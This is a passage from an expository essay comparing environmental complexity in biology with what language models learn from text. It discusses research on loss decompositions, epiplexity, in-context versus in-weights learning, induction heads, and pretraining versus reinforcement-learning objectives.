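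Dalla Riva doesn't claim that ordinary training minimises this sum, and the right value of β for a real model is unknown. The calculation is still useful for ranking distinctions. As the pressure towards simplicity increases, the first two groups to merge are those whose separation saves the least relative to the entropy it adds.

The saving also depends on how reliable the cue is. The figure of 0.53 bits assumes that the earlier text establishes whether the lake is frozen. Suppose the text instead gives only a hint, such as a mention of heavy coats, and the hint points to the right state 80% of the time. After a hint of ice, the best probability to assign to "skated" is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74, and the average loss is 0.83 bits. The hint saves 0.17 bits, about a third of the original 0.53. If the hint is right only 60% of the time, it saves about 0.02 bits.

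### Experiments with very small models

Dalla Riva tested these ideas on a very small transformer based on microgpt, a teaching program by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy. The texts were translations of *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland* in five languages, Dante's *Commedia* in seven and the *Communist Manifesto* in ten. The language of a passage served as the state of the world, which is a sensible choice because the same few letters have different likely continuations in Finnish and in French.

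Some of the results involve no training. Dalla Riva reduced passages from *Alice* and the *Manifesto* to small tables of contexts and next-token frequencies, from which he could calculate every quantity in the formula exactly. As he added languages and contexts, the number of groups that an encoding had to separate rose from 1 to 2, 3 and 5, and the excess loss matched the formula each time. Because the formula is a theorem, the match checks the calculation but provides no evidence about trained models. He also increased β step by step and compared the best encoding at each step with the rule for merging one pair of groups at a time. The rule predicted every merger for the *Commedia* and all but one for the *Manifesto*. It can miss a merger because it only compares encodings that differ by one split or merger, and the best encoding can change by more than that.

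In other experiments, Dalla Riva trained models on English, French and German and then measured their loss on other texts. Loss was higher on Italian and Finnish, and higher still on the Voynich manuscript, a book in an undeciphered script. Separately trained models also disagreed more on the less familiar texts. The theory predicts this pattern, but so would almost any account of how models handle unfamiliar text, so the results support the theory only weakly.

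A test with program code is more informative. Dalla Riva trained models on code from a textbook on Lisp, a programming language that relies heavily on nested brackets. He varied the share of the training code that kept its brackets and deleted them from the rest. No training text included a label for balanced or unbalanced code. He compared each model's loss on correctly bracketed code with its loss on the same code with the brackets shuffled. A positive score means the model predicted the correct version better.

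| Share of training code with brackets | Score |
|---|---|
| 0% | −0.002 |
| 10% | 0.46 |
| 100% | 0.78 |

The model with no brackets in its training data could not have learned the distinction, so its score is unsurprising. Including brackets in a tenth of the code produced more than half of the full effect, even though training scored only next-token predictions. However, the models may not have learned to match each bracket with its partner. The shuffled code has brackets in the same places as the original, but some opening brackets have become closing ones and vice versa, and a model might detect many of these swaps from the neighbouring characters alone.

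Dalla Riva, the only author of this work, describes the models as laboratory organisms for testing theory, not as stand-ins for the large systems that companies deploy. His theorem concerns the lowest attainable loss and doesn't guarantee that training will reach it. Even a model that separates two states may make poor use of the difference. He also rejects a reading of training as evolution like the one van Oostendorp and D'Alessandro propose. He sees weight changes within one training run as development, and says selection happens between whole models, when developers copy some and abandon others.

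### Differences that leave no trace in text

Dalla Riva calls states of the world linguistically equivalent if they lead to the same distribution over next tokens in every possible context. Suppose two batches of tea smell slightly different, but nobody would write about them differently. However large its corpus, a model could reach the lowest possible loss while treating them as the same tea. An animal with a good nose might distinguish them at once, and would benefit from doing so if one batch were spoiled. Text is therefore a simpler environment than a habitat in at least this respect.

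In other cases, such as the Lisp code without brackets, people could write about the difference, but the corpus contains no context where it affects the next token. Correct and incorrect nesting are easy to tell apart in print but look identical without the brackets. More varied text can fix this, but it can't help with the two teas. Dalla Riva shows that when the number of states is finite, a finite set of well-chosen contexts is enough to separate every pair that text can separate.

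If a trained model produces the same output for two states in every context, no prompt will make it distinguish them. But a prompt can bring out a distinction that the model makes only in certain contexts, which is why a model may fail with one wording of a question and succeed with another.

The states that text can distinguish also depend on what people write, which changes over time. A new word for a smell could make the two teas distinguishable in text. Models also increasingly generate some of the text that later models learn from.

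### Noise is not variety

A page of random letters, with all 26 equally likely at every position, has the most variety possible, with an entropy of about 4.7 bits per letter. But the best prediction gives each letter a probability of 1 in 26, whatever came before. In Dalla Riva's formula, the irreducible entropy is very high and merging states adds nothing to it. By the biological definition, random text is a simple environment because a single response suits every condition.

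Entropy is therefore a poor measure of how much a model can learn from a corpus. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, propose a measure that leaves the noise out. Imagine sending someone a body of data in two parts. The first part is a program that assigns probabilities to possible data, and the second is whatever extra information the receiver needs to pick out the actual data. A longer program may predict the data better and so shorten the second part. Among all programs that run within a time limit T, take the one that makes the expected total shortest:

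length of the program + expected value of log₂(1 / probability the program gives to the data)

The length of this program in bits is the data's epiplexity, and the second term is the data's time-bounded entropy. For a million random bits, the best program is a few lines that give 0 and 1 equal probability, so the epiplexity is close to zero and the entropy is a million bits. For a string that repeats 01 half a million times, both epiplexity and entropy are tiny. Data have high epiplexity when they contain many regularities that a short program can't express.

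The same accounting suggests that a large corpus can justify rare distinctions. Suppose a program needs an extra 1,000 bits of code to separate the frozen lake from the open one, and that this saves 0.0005 bits per token. The savings equal the added code length after two million tokens, which is tiny by the standards of pretraining. If training really did trade program length against loss in this way, a preference for short programs would remove only very rare or very slight distinctions.

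The time limit makes the measure depend on the observer. A pseudorandom generator is a short program that stretches a small random key into a long string that looks random. An observer with unlimited time could try every key and find the pattern. Finzi and colleagues prove that for any observer with a practical amount of computation, the string has almost maximal entropy and almost no epiplexity. The proof applies to generators that meet the standard cryptographic definition, which cryptographers believe is possible. The result fits Lewontin's view that an environment can't be defined without specifying the organism, since the same data can contain a lot of structure for one learner and only noise for another.

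Finzi and colleagues estimate epiplexity from a neural network's loss as it trains on the data. A rough estimate is the area under the loss curve above its final level. Suppose a model's loss on a bus timetable averages 4 bits above its final value for 1,000 tokens and then stays flat. The estimate is 4,000 bits. On random letters the loss never falls, so the estimate is zero. On varied prose the loss might average only half a bit above its final value, but for a million tokens, which gives 500,000 bits. Finzi and colleagues also have a more rigorous method that is 2 to 10 times slower, and the two methods usually rank datasets in the same order.

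They applied the measure to cellular automata, rows of cells that are each on or off. At every step, a fixed rule sets each cell according to its own state and those of its two neighbours. They trained language models to predict the state of a row of 64 cells after 48 steps. Under rule 15, the models quickly learned to predict perfectly. Under rule 30, they made no progress, although the rule is just as short and involves no chance. Under rule 54, the only one of the three with high epiplexity, their loss fell slowly throughout training.

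Natural text was more like rule 54. Finzi and colleagues compared web pages, records of chess games and small images, using models of up to 160 million parameters. The web text had the most epiplexity, followed by the chess games. The images contained the most information in total, but over 99% of it was unpredictable detail such as exact pixel values. Even in the web text, structure made up only a tiny fraction of the information.

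So text contains a lot of structure that a model can learn. But epiplexity measures the amount of structure, not what it is about, and Finzi and colleagues warn that the structure may be irrelevant to any particular task. Epiplexity also doesn't distinguish between the kinds of structure that matter for environmental complexity. For example, one intricate rule that applies everywhere could require a long program without requiring different responses to different conditions.

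Another of their experiments comes closer to cue use. A program generated sequences of 512 symbols, using eight distinct symbols, in which each symbol set the probabilities for the next. Each sequence had its own table of probabilities, and the model received part of the table before the sequence. It could look up the probabilities for the symbols that part covered, but it had to estimate those for the other symbols from what had followed them earlier in the sequence. The trained models reached a loss that required doing both. Epiplexity was higher when part of the table was hidden than when all or none of it was. The program that generated the data had the whole table, so it never had to estimate any probabilities.

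Finzi and colleagues compare this to a remark about murder mysteries by Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI. The writer may choose the murderer before starting the book, but a model that correctly predicts the name at the end must have worked it out from the evidence. The murderer's identity is a good example of a hidden condition with cues, but inferring it may lower the average loss very little. With eight equally likely suspects, a correct deduction saves 3 bits. If the novel is 100,000 tokens long and the deduction helps only once, the saving is 0.00003 bits per token.

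### Whether text needs stakes

Some of an animal's mistakes do more harm than others, as with the jellyfish's misses and false alarms, but the next-token loss doesn't measure harm. Suppose a field guide describes a mushroom as "deadly" and a letter begins "Dear Madam". If a model gives "deadly" and "Madam" each a probability of 0.2, its loss is 2.32 bits for either word. Someone might object that nothing is at stake in text, so its variety isn't the kind that could favour flexible behaviour.

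But the best prediction still changes with the context. Dalla Riva's formula doesn't refer to harm, and a model that merges two states its training contexts distinguish has a higher loss than one that separates them. These differences affect how well the model does and call for different responses, which is all the biological definition of complexity requires. Variety therefore matters even when the stakes are equal.

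In one way, cues are more useful for lowering the loss than they are to many animals. The duck had no use for the weaker of its two cues, because that cue never changed its best choice. Suppose a model had to predict the word "froze" or "thawed" in a record of those same winters. With no cue, it should give "froze" a probability of 0.30. With the cue, it should give 0.39 after a cold October and 0.22 after a mild one, which lowers its average loss by about 0.02 bits. The model can shift its probabilities slightly, while the duck can only stay or go. Any cue that changes the odds can therefore lower the loss, if the model can use it without becoming worse at something else.

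The loss also removes the regularity that comes from one error being much worse than the other. A predictor has no response that is safe in every condition, as constant fleeing is for the jellyfish, because giving more probability to one token leaves less for the others. Text can still be regular because some conditions are far more common than others. If the lake in the example were frozen 99% of the time, distinguishing the two states would save only 0.025 bits in that context, compared with 0.53 when they are equally likely.

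This reply doesn't establish that text favours the same distinctions as a habitat would. The value of a distinction in pretraining depends on how often it affects the next token and how much it shifts the probabilities. Suppose the difference between British and American spelling matters at one token in 200, and the difference between a safe and a fatal dose of a drug matters at one in a million. If both shift the probabilities equally, the spelling counts 5,000 times as much towards the average loss. Dalla Riva gives the similar examples of mathematical validity, correct code and consistency over a long passage, which matter a great deal to people but may affect the next token only slightly, while fine details of spelling can affect it strongly. He suggests that later training on other tasks can restore some of the distinctions that pretraining neglects.

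People tend to write about things that matter to them, so a corpus partly reflects the stakes in their lives. Warnings about poisonous mushrooms exist because people have died. But the amount of writing on a subject is a poor guide to how much harm a mistake about it would do. A film star's name may appear thousands of times as often as the mark that distinguishes a deadly mushroom from an edible one, and the next-token loss does not weight errors by the harm they could cause.

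## Whether varied training data produces flexible responses

Water fleas grow a protective helmet and a tail spine when they detect chemicals from their predators. Without these chemicals, fleas with the same genes save energy by developing an ordinary body. *An Evolutionary Perspective on Modes of Learning in Transformers* (Ku, Griffiths and Chan, 2025) compares this plasticity to in-context learning, and fixed, inherited traits to in-weights learning, in which training stores the solution to a task in the weights, so the model doesn't need to get it from the context.

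A language model can store the capital of France in its weights because the answer is the same in almost every document. The name of a heroine's sister differs from novel to novel, so the model has to take it from the earlier pages. Whether storing an answer or reading it from the context works better seems to depend on how stable the answer is across documents and how reliably the context indicates it. Ku and colleagues varied stability and reliability separately.

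### Stable tasks and reliable cues

One of their tasks uses Omniglot, a collection of 1,623 handwritten characters from many alphabets. Each character has a hidden label, 0 or 1. The model receives two labelled images and then a third, the query, whose label it must predict. One of the labelled images always shows the same character as the query, so the model can either copy that label or use one it stored during training.

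Cue reliability, ρ, is the probability that a label in the context is correct, so the labels are useless at ρ = 0.5. To vary stability, the experimenters let the characters' true labels change between training steps. Stability, α, is 1 if labels never change and 0 if each label is as likely to flip as to stay.

Storing a label helps little unless labels are very stable. Each training step uses 128 sequences, so a given character is the query about once every 13 steps. At α = 0.95, a label has a 2.5% chance of flipping at each step, so a label from 13 steps ago is correct only about 76% of the time. Copying from a context with ρ = 0.9 would be more accurate than a perfect memory. At α = 0.999, the old label would be correct 99% of the time, and memory would be more accurate than copying.

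In the other task, the context contains ten points on a sine wave, and the model must predict the wave's value at an eleventh position. Random noise in the ten points makes the cue less reliable. At each training step, the wave's new amplitude and phase (its height and horizontal position) equal α times the previous values plus 1 − α times freshly drawn ones, so a higher α again means more stability.

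For each task, Ku and colleagues trained four-layer transformers for 50,000 steps at 132 combinations of stability and reliability. They then gave each model contexts from a different task, so that the context implied one answer and the training implied another. They calculated a preference score:

preference score = E_weights / (E_context + E_weights)

E_context is the model's error if the answer implied by the context counts as correct, and E_weights is its error if the answer implied by training does. A model with an E_context of 0.1 and an E_weights of 0.9 would score 0.9. A score near 1 means the model relies on the context, and a score near 0 means it relies on its weights.

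The results mostly match what biologists would predict. Models relied on the context when the task changed quickly and the cues were reliable, and relied on it less when the cues were noisy. The score generally fell steeply as α approached 1. In Omniglot, the outcome depended largely on cue reliability at every α below 0.95, which makes sense if stored labels go out of date so quickly.

The sine-wave results are harder to interpret because the formula that makes successive waves more alike also narrows the range of waves. Averaging old values with new ones reduces their variance to (1 − α)/(1 + α) of its value at α = 0. At α = 0.8 that is one ninth, so waves typically differ from the average wave by only a third as much. One average wave stored in the weights would then fit most of the tasks fairly well. The low-stability models were therefore trained on waves that were more varied as well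 as faster-changing, and the experiment can't separate the two effects. Omniglot avoids this problem, since about half of the labels are 1 at any level of stability.

The biological prediction had one clear exception. When the labels in the context were always correct and the true labels never changed, the Omniglot models still strongly preferred the context. Evolutionary theory predicts that selection would remove plasticity in such a stable environment, because keeping it has a downside. Ku and colleagues suggest that keeping in-context learning may have almost no downside for a transformer, or that memorising 1,623 labels may be too hard to be worth it. A model that copies labels perfectly from the context also has a loss close to zero, so training hardly changes its weights.

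*Environmental variability and network structure determine the optimal plasticity mechanisms* (Giannakakis, Khajehabdollahi and Levina, 2023) reports a similar pattern in simulations where a population did evolve. Each agent is a small network that predicts the value of a food from its ingredients. It then receives the true value, with some noise, and adjusts its connections. Its predictions have no effect on which food comes next. The ingredients' values switch back and forth between two sets during the agent's life. A genetic algorithm selects the agents that predict best, so the speed of learning can evolve.

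Agents evolved to learn faster when the two sets of values differed more, and more slowly when the feedback was noisier. When the sets were fairly similar and the noise was high, the agents evolved not to learn at all. As switches became more frequent, the evolved learning rate rose, then fell, eventually to zero, because each set of values didn't last long enough for learning to help. Rapid change within an individual's lifetime can thus make plasticity useless. In Ku and colleagues' experiments, the task never changes within a context, so their most volatile setting doesn't have this problem.

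### From context to weights

In 1953 the biologist Conrad Waddington published a breeding experiment with fruit flies. He exposed pupae to heat, and some of them developed wings that lacked the usual cross-veins. He bred only from these flies and repeated the procedure over many generations, until some flies developed such wings without the heat. Biologists call it genetic assimilation when a trait that once depended on a cue consistently develops without it.

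Ku and colleagues observed something similar in Omniglot when the true labels never changed. The models relied on the context early in training and then gradually shifted to their weights. Singh and colleagues had reported in 2023 that in-context learning can appear early in training and fade later. With sine waves at α = 0.8, however, the models began with an approximate wave stored in their weights and came to rely on the context only later.

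Ku and colleagues explain the difference by how hard each strategy is to learn. They measured difficulty by adding up a model's losses over the whole of training, so a strategy that the model learns quickly has a lower total. They measured in-context learning in a setting where only the context was informative, and in-weights learning in one where only the weights could help. Copying a label was easier than memorising 1,623 labels, and storing one wave was easier than learning to fit a new wave to ten points. In each task, the models adopted the easier strategy first.

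Reducing the number of characters made memorising easier. Seeing each of N characters at least once takes roughly N ln N random draws, which is about 12,000 for 1,623 characters and 460 for 100. With α = 0.999 and ρ = 0.95, models trained on all 1,623 characters relied mainly on the context throughout. Models trained on 100 characters started with a score below 0.2 and later switched to the context.

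The late switch is a little surprising, since a perfectly up-to-date memory would be right more often than a context with 5% wrong labels. The training schedule might explain it. Each label flips about 25 times during the run, but the weight updates shrink towards the end, so the weights may then change too slowly to keep up. If so, some of the apparent preference for flexibility comes from the limit on how fast the weights can change.

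The parallel with genetic assimilation also has limits. Waddington chose which flies would breed, while a transformer is trained by the same procedure throughout. Ku and colleagues claim only that the two processes solve the same kind of problem, not that they share a mechanism. They leave open whether early in-context learning helps a model store a solution later, as biologists think plasticity sometimes helps a population evolve a fixed trait.

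### Data that resemble language

Before GPT-3, researchers who wanted a network to learn from a few examples usually trained it for that purpose. They gave it a new task in every sequence, so memorized answers did not help. Language models acquired the ability without being trained this way. In *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, Chan, Santoro and colleagues (2022) proposed that the statistics of natural data were part of the reason.

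They also used Omniglot, but each character kept the same label throughout training. A sequence contained eight labelled images and a query. In what they called bursty sequences, the query's character appeared three times among the eight images, and so did a distracting character, so the model couldn't just pick the most common label. In the other sequences, the characters were random. Language is also bursty, since a rare surname tends to appear many times in one article and nowhere in the next hundred.

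After training the model, the researchers tested in-context learning by giving it four examples each of two characters it had never seen, with newly assigned labels. They tested in-weights learning with characters the model had seen in training but that were missing from the context, where a random guess would be right about once in 1,600 attempts.

A higher proportion of bursty sequences improved in-context learning and weakened in-weights learning. Increasing the number of characters from 100 to 1,600, and then to 12,800 by rotating and flipping the images, had the same effect. In-context learning also became stronger when a character could have different labels in different sequences, or when images of the same character varied more. The experiments of Ku and colleagues suggest that this happens because burstiness provides useful cues, a large number of characters makes memorising harder,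 and changing labels make the stored answer less stable. A combination of many kinds of item overall and the same few recurring in the short run also favoured learning over innate responses in Dridi and Lehmann's model.

In most of these experiments, a model either memorized labels or learned them from context. Large language models can do both, and Chan and colleagues got a model to do both by making some characters much more common than others. They used a Zipfian distribution, in which the frequency of the character with rank r is proportional to 1/r^a. At a = 1, the ten most common of 12,800 characters make up about 29% of the draws. The model memorized the labels of those ten and used the context for new characters. At a = 0, all characters were equally rare and the model memorized none of the labels, while a much higher exponent eliminated in-context learning. Word frequencies in natural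 languages have an exponent of about 1, though Chan and colleagues warn that the best value may differ under other training conditions.

The same data didn't produce in-context learning in recurrent networks, an older design that processes a sequence one item at a time and carries a summary forward. Chan and colleagues matched these networks to the transformer in size and depth and tried many settings, but the networks never did better than chance on the new characters. Whether varied data favours flexible responses therefore also depends on the learner's design.

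Chan and colleagues noticed that some models lost their early reliance on context during training, but attributed the balance mainly to the data. Later findings, including Singh and colleagues' work on fading in-context learning and the reversals that Ku and colleagues found, show that the balance also depends on when training stops and on which strategy is easier to learn.

### Retrieval among memorised tasks

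A sceptic could argue that this flexibility is not real, because the model may have memorised many tasks and use the context only to identify which one it faces. Xie and colleagues proposed a theory of this kind in 2021, in which examples in the context help a model locate a concept it learned in pretraining. Chan and colleagues reported that their models could label characters absent from training. This rules out simple recall of the characters, but the task was still to find a matching image and copy its label, which the models had done many times.

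In *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) designed a test in which retrieval and more general learning give different answers. Each input is a list of eight numbers, and the output is a weighted sum of them plus noise. The eight weights in the sum define a task. The model receives up to 16 inputs with their outputs and has to predict each output from the examples before it. Training uses a limited number of tasks, M, and the test uses new ones.

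They compared the transformer with two ideal predictors. One is a memoriser, which stores the M training tasks and treats the present task as one of them. It predicts with an average of those tasks, each weighted in proportion to exp(−S/2σ²), where S is the sum of the task's squared errors on the examples so far and σ² is the noise variance. The other is ridge regression, which allows any coefficients but treats small ones as more likely.

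Suppose each task has a single coefficient, which is 1 or −1 in the two training tasks and 0.4 in the new task. The noise variance is 0.25, as in the main experiment. After one example with an input of 1 and an output of 0.4, the memoriser gives 96% of the weight to the first task and estimates a coefficient of 0.92. Ridge regression estimates 0.4/(1 + 0.25) = 0.32. After 16 such examples, ridge regression's estimate is 0.39, but the memoriser's has moved further from the correct value, to 1.00, because almost all the weight is now on the first task.

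With up to about 64 training tasks, the transformer behaved like the memoriser and did badly on new tasks. With more tasks, its predictions moved towards ridge regression. Raventós and colleagues found a threshold between 2¹⁴ and 2¹⁵ tasks, or roughly 16,000 to 33,000. Just below the threshold, training on more sequences from the same limited set of tasks made the transformer more like the memoriser, while above it, doing so made the transformer more like ridge regression. A smaller transformer had a threshold between 2¹¹ and 2¹² tasks.

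The transformer couldn't have done this by storing a task close to every possible one. Each time Raventós and colleagues doubled the number of coefficients, from 8 to 16 to 32, the threshold only doubled, while the number of tasks needed to cover the possibilities grows exponentially. The transformer also did better on new tasks than a memoriser whose stored tasks were deliberately blurred, which suggests that it wasn't just storing imprecise copies of the training tasks.

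This result complicates the idea that pressure to reduce the loss produces flexibility. The memoriser has the lowest possible loss on the training tasks, so a transformer that behaves like ridge regression has a slightly higher training loss than it could. Something besides variety in the data must therefore help keep the transformer from settling on the memoriser's solution. Raventós and colleagues found that a penalty on large weights lowered the threshold and that extra capacity in a small model raised it, so limits on what the model can store may be part of the reason.

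The retrieval objection seems right for models trained on few tasks but wrong, at least in its simple form, for models trained on more tasks than the threshold. A weaker form can survive, because the new tasks were still weighted sums and the model may have retrieved a general method for finding the coefficients. Riechers, Bigelow and colleagues (2025) argue in *Next-token pretraining implies in-context learning* that next-token training leads models to adapt to their context, but that their performance on any task depends mathematically on the set of tasks in pretraining. On this view, every model relies on what it learned before when it adapts. The same is true of any learner that starts with some expectations, so the weaker objection doesn't distinguish language models from animals.

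Retrieving stored responses would also be enough for plasticity. A water flea inherits the ability to develop with or without a helmet, and a chemical cue determines which form develops. If a language model stored thousands of responses and selected among them by context, it would still respond to its conditions in the way the environmental complexity thesis describes. But it would lack the stronger kind of flexibility, in which experience can change the rules that govern behaviour.

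### One complex rule or many different ones

Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2024), in *Intelligence at the Edge of Chaos*, conjecture that "creating intelligence may require only exposure to complexity". They trained copies of GPT-2, an early language model, on cellular automata of the kind that Finzi and colleagues used, with one rule per copy. They then froze the main layers and trained only the input and output layers on new tasks. These included puzzles in which shapes on a grid change colour, rotate or move, and predicting the next move in chess games between strong players.

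Zhang and colleagues measured the complexity of a rule's output with a method that counts distinct patterns in a sequence. Copies trained on more complex output learned the puzzles faster, with a correlation of 0.73 for the easy puzzles and 0.39 for the hard ones. The correlation with accuracy in chess was 0.44. However, copies trained on several rules with chaotic output did poorly on the hard puzzles and chess, so they conclude that the best training data are complex but partly predictable. When they shuffled the time order of an automaton's rows but kept each row intact, the copies took much longer to learn the easy puzzles, so complex patterns within the rows were evidently not enough.

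This is at best indirect evidence about environmental complexity. Each copy of GPT-2 had one rule that applied everywhere, so it never had to work out from the context which rule to use. The test also measured how well the frozen layers supported further training, not whether the model could adapt with its weights fixed.

*Training Language Models via Neural Cellular Automata* (Lee, Han et al., 2026) came closer by using a new rule for every sequence. Each automaton is a 12 by 12 grid of cells with ten possible states each, and its rule is a small neural network with random weights. A transformer has to infer the rule from the earlier grids to predict the later ones, because almost every rule is new and memorising them would be useless.

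After training transformers on 164 million tokens of these grids, Lee and colleagues trained them on ordinary text. On educational web pages, a model with 3 billion parameters reached a perplexity about 6% lower than a model that had skipped the grids. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss, so the loss was about 0.09 bits per token lower. In another comparison, the grids were better preparation than 1.6 billion tokens of natural text. Most of the benefit came from the attention layers, the parts of a transformer that let it use earlier tokens when it processes the current one. Lee and colleagues suggest that a model early in training can make easy progress on text by learning which words go together, but has to infer a rule from the start when it trains on the grids.

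The best level of complexity depended on what the model was trained on next. Web text benefited most from the least compressible grids, and program code from grids of intermediate complexity. But the main comparisons varied the complexity of the rules, not their number, so they don't show how much of the benefit came from having a different rule each time. The gains in reasoning were also uneven. On a set of school mathematics problems, the share that a fine-tuned model solved at least once in 32 attempts rose only from 36.6% to 37.9%.

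### Evidence from natural text

Experiments on natural text have focused on repetition within a context. Many of them test for induction heads, parts of the attention layers that help a model continue a repeated pattern. If a text contains "Clara Voss" and "Clara" appears again, an induction head raises the probability of "Voss". This is a simple form of in-context learning, because the head can do the same for a name that never appeared in training.

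In *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025) trained small transformers on a billion tokens of English web text. They varied the proportion of passages in which some pair of adjacent tokens occurred more than once, while keeping passage length fixed. More repetition led to stronger induction heads, and at the lowest proportion, 30%, none formed. None formed in contexts of 16 tokens or fewer either, perhaps because such short passages seldom repeat a pair. In further experiments with partly or wholly artificial sequences, the outcome depended on both how often pairs repeated and how reliable the repetitions were. Cue reliability played a similar role in the experiments of Ku and colleagues.

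Chen, Luo and Pan (2026), in *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, traced induction heads to specific training passages. They estimated which passages contributed most to the heads, then retrained Pythia models with 14 to 160 million parameters on altered data. Removing the most influential passages, at most a tenth of the data, delayed or weakened the heads, and duplicating those passages made the heads form sooner. Removing or duplicating random passages had little effect. The models' in-context learning improved or worsened along with the heads.

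The influential passages were often very repetitive. They included markup for mathematical documents, database records and a meaningless string of letters repeated over and over. The repeated content differs between passages, so a model can predict it only by using the context. The altered models eventually reached induction scores similar to those of the other models. Chen and colleagues conclude that the influential passages mainly affect how fast the heads form, and that text in general contains enough repetition to produce them.

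*Parallel Structures in Pre-training Data Yield In-Context Learning* (2024) examines phrases that follow the same template within a context, such as a series of questions and answers. Removing these structures from the training data reduced accuracy on in-context tasks by 51.1% in relative terms, compared with 1.5% for removing random tokens. It also had a larger effect than removing exact repetitions. Models apparently learn from passages where the pattern recurs but the words change, which is closer to inferring a task than to copying words.

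It is less clear how much in-context learning depends on induction heads. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) tested trained models on learning artificial sequences from context. With these heads disabled, models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters fell to chance, and one with 3 billion did much worse than before. But *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) found no statistically significant relationship across eight small models between the strength of the best induction head and the benefit from context, though a sample that small could easily miss a moderate relationship. Disabling another part of the same layer did at least comparable damage, so the heads don't seem to work alone. *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough* (2025) also cites research in which removing a small fraction of the strongest heads cut the benefit of examples on abstract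 pattern tasks by at most 32%.

The experiments on text therefore support the small-scale finding that models acquire in-context learning from data in which earlier tokens help predict later ones. They provide much less evidence on the trade-off with in-weights learning, because they don't vary how stable the facts in a corpus are. In Ku and colleagues' experiments, a task changes during training, whereas developers usually shuffle pretraining documents, so most instability in pretraining comes from differences between documents. The closest small-scale match is Chan and colleagues' experiment in which a character's label varied between sequences but stayed the same within each one. Varying the labels this way strengthened in-context learning.

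The number of tasks is even harder to apply to a language corpus. Raventós and colleagues could count their tasks because each was a list of coefficients, but they acknowledge that it is unclear how to divide a language corpus into tasks. A thousand recipes could count as a thousand tasks or as one, so nobody can use their threshold to work out how varied a corpus has to be.

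## What is missing when predictions do not affect later inputs

Writing down the objectives of pretraining and reinforcement learning shows exactly what a model lacks when its predictions don't affect what it reads next.

### The two objectives

Let x₁, x₂, … be the tokens of a passage, D the distribution of passages in the corpus, and θ the model's weights. Pretraining adjusts θ to lower the expected next-token loss:

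L(θ) = E_D[ −Σₜ log p_θ(xₜ₊₁ | x₁ … xₜ) ]

E_D is an average over passages from the corpus. The gradient, written ∇, lists how much the loss would change with a small increase in each weight. The weights affect the model's probabilities but not D, so the gradient of the average is the average of the gradients:

∇L(θ) = −E_D[ Σₜ ∇ log p_θ(xₜ₊₁ | x₁ … xₜ) ]

In reinforcement learning, the model's probabilities for its possible actions make up its policy, π_θ. An episode τ is a series of observations and actions, o₁, a₁, o₂, a₂ and so on, with a total reward R(τ). The history hₜ is everything up to and including observation oₜ. Training tries to raise the expected reward:

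J(θ) = Σ_τ P_θ(τ) R(τ)

P_θ(τ) = P(o₁) × Πₜ π_θ(aₜ | hₜ) P(oₜ₊₁ | hₜ, aₜ)

The second line gives the probability of an episode. The environment produces the observations and the policy the actions, so the weights now help determine which episodes occur.

To find the gradient, note first that the reward for a given episode doesn't depend on the weights, so ∇J = Σ_τ R(τ) ∇P_θ(τ). The derivative of a logarithm is ∇log P = ∇P/P, so we can replace ∇P with P ∇log P, which turns the sum back into an average over episodes. The logarithm also turns the long product into a sum, and the environment's terms drop out of the gradient because they don't contain θ. This leaves the policy gradient:

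∇J(θ) = E[ R(τ) Σₜ ∇ log π_θ(aₜ | hₜ) ]

On average, a reward that came before an action has no effect on that action's update. For any history, the sum of π_θ ∇log π_θ over all possible actions equals the gradient of the sum of their probabilities. That sum is always 1, so its gradient is zero. We can therefore replace R(τ) with Gₜ, which credits action aₜ with the total reward that comes after it.

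Suppose a model has to choose which of two files to open, and gets a reward of 1 only if it then repairs the program. It succeeds 80% of the time if it opens the first file and 10% of the time if it opens the second. If it opens the first file with probability q, its expected reward is 0.8q + 0.1(1 − q), or 0.1 + 0.7q, so reinforcement learning pushes q towards 1. Now suppose that pretraining includes many records of programmers facing this choice, and that they opened the first file 40% of the time. The pretraining loss on the choice is lowest when q is 0.4, whatever happened after the programmers opened the file. A model that acted on these probabilities would repair the program 38% of the time.

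We can also write down the term that pretraining lacks. If the model's outputs did change the distribution of its data, D would depend on θ as well. With ℓ_θ(x) for the loss on passage x, the gradient would have two parts:

∇E[ℓ_θ(x)] = E[∇ℓ_θ(x)] + E[ℓ_θ(x) ∇ log D_θ(x)]

The first part improves the predictions on the existing data. The second part shifts the data towards passages with a lower loss, and it is zero in pretraining.

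### Sutton and Patel on whether prediction is a goal

Richard Sutton, who won the 2024 Turing Award for his work on reinforcement learning, thinks next-token prediction is not a goal because the predictions don't influence the tokens that arrive. In a September 2025 interview, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel suggested that a language model's goal is to predict the next token. Sutton replied, "Tokens come at you, and if you predict them, you don't influence them." He follows the computer scientist John McCarthy in defining intelligence as the computational part of the ability to achieve goals, and he thinks a system that only predicts has no "substantive goal".

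Sutton also claimed that language models have no ground truth, meaning nothing that settles whether an output was right. This is reasonable for a conversation, where many replies would do and none is marked correct, but it seems wrong for pretraining, where the corpus supplies the correct token every time. He also said that the next token is what a model should say, not what the world will do in response. But during pretraining, the next token is something that happens regardless of what the model predicts. Of his objections, the one that applies most clearly to pretraining is that the model's predictions do not influence its later inputs.

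Patel had already suggested in the interview that next-token prediction is a kind of reinforcement learning with a very short horizon. He developed the idea in an October 2025 essay, *Some thoughts on the Sutton interview*, where he argued that imitation and reinforcement learning are continuous with each other. On his account, each episode lasts for one token. The model guesses the token and is rewarded according to how well it predicted the true one.

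The mathematics partly supports him. Suppose the model samples a token from its own probabilities and gets a reward of 1 if it matches the corpus and 0 if it doesn't. Its expected reward is p, the probability it gave to the correct token, and the gradient of that reward is ∇p = p ∇log p. Lowering the next-token loss means following ∇log p, so for that token the two updates point in the same direction and differ only in size.

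When the model gave "skated" a probability of 0.20, the reward-based update would have been a fifth as large as the one from the loss. At a probability of 0.001, it would be a thousandth as large, and the model would need about 1,000 attempts on average to sample the right token once, a delay that pretraining doesn't have.

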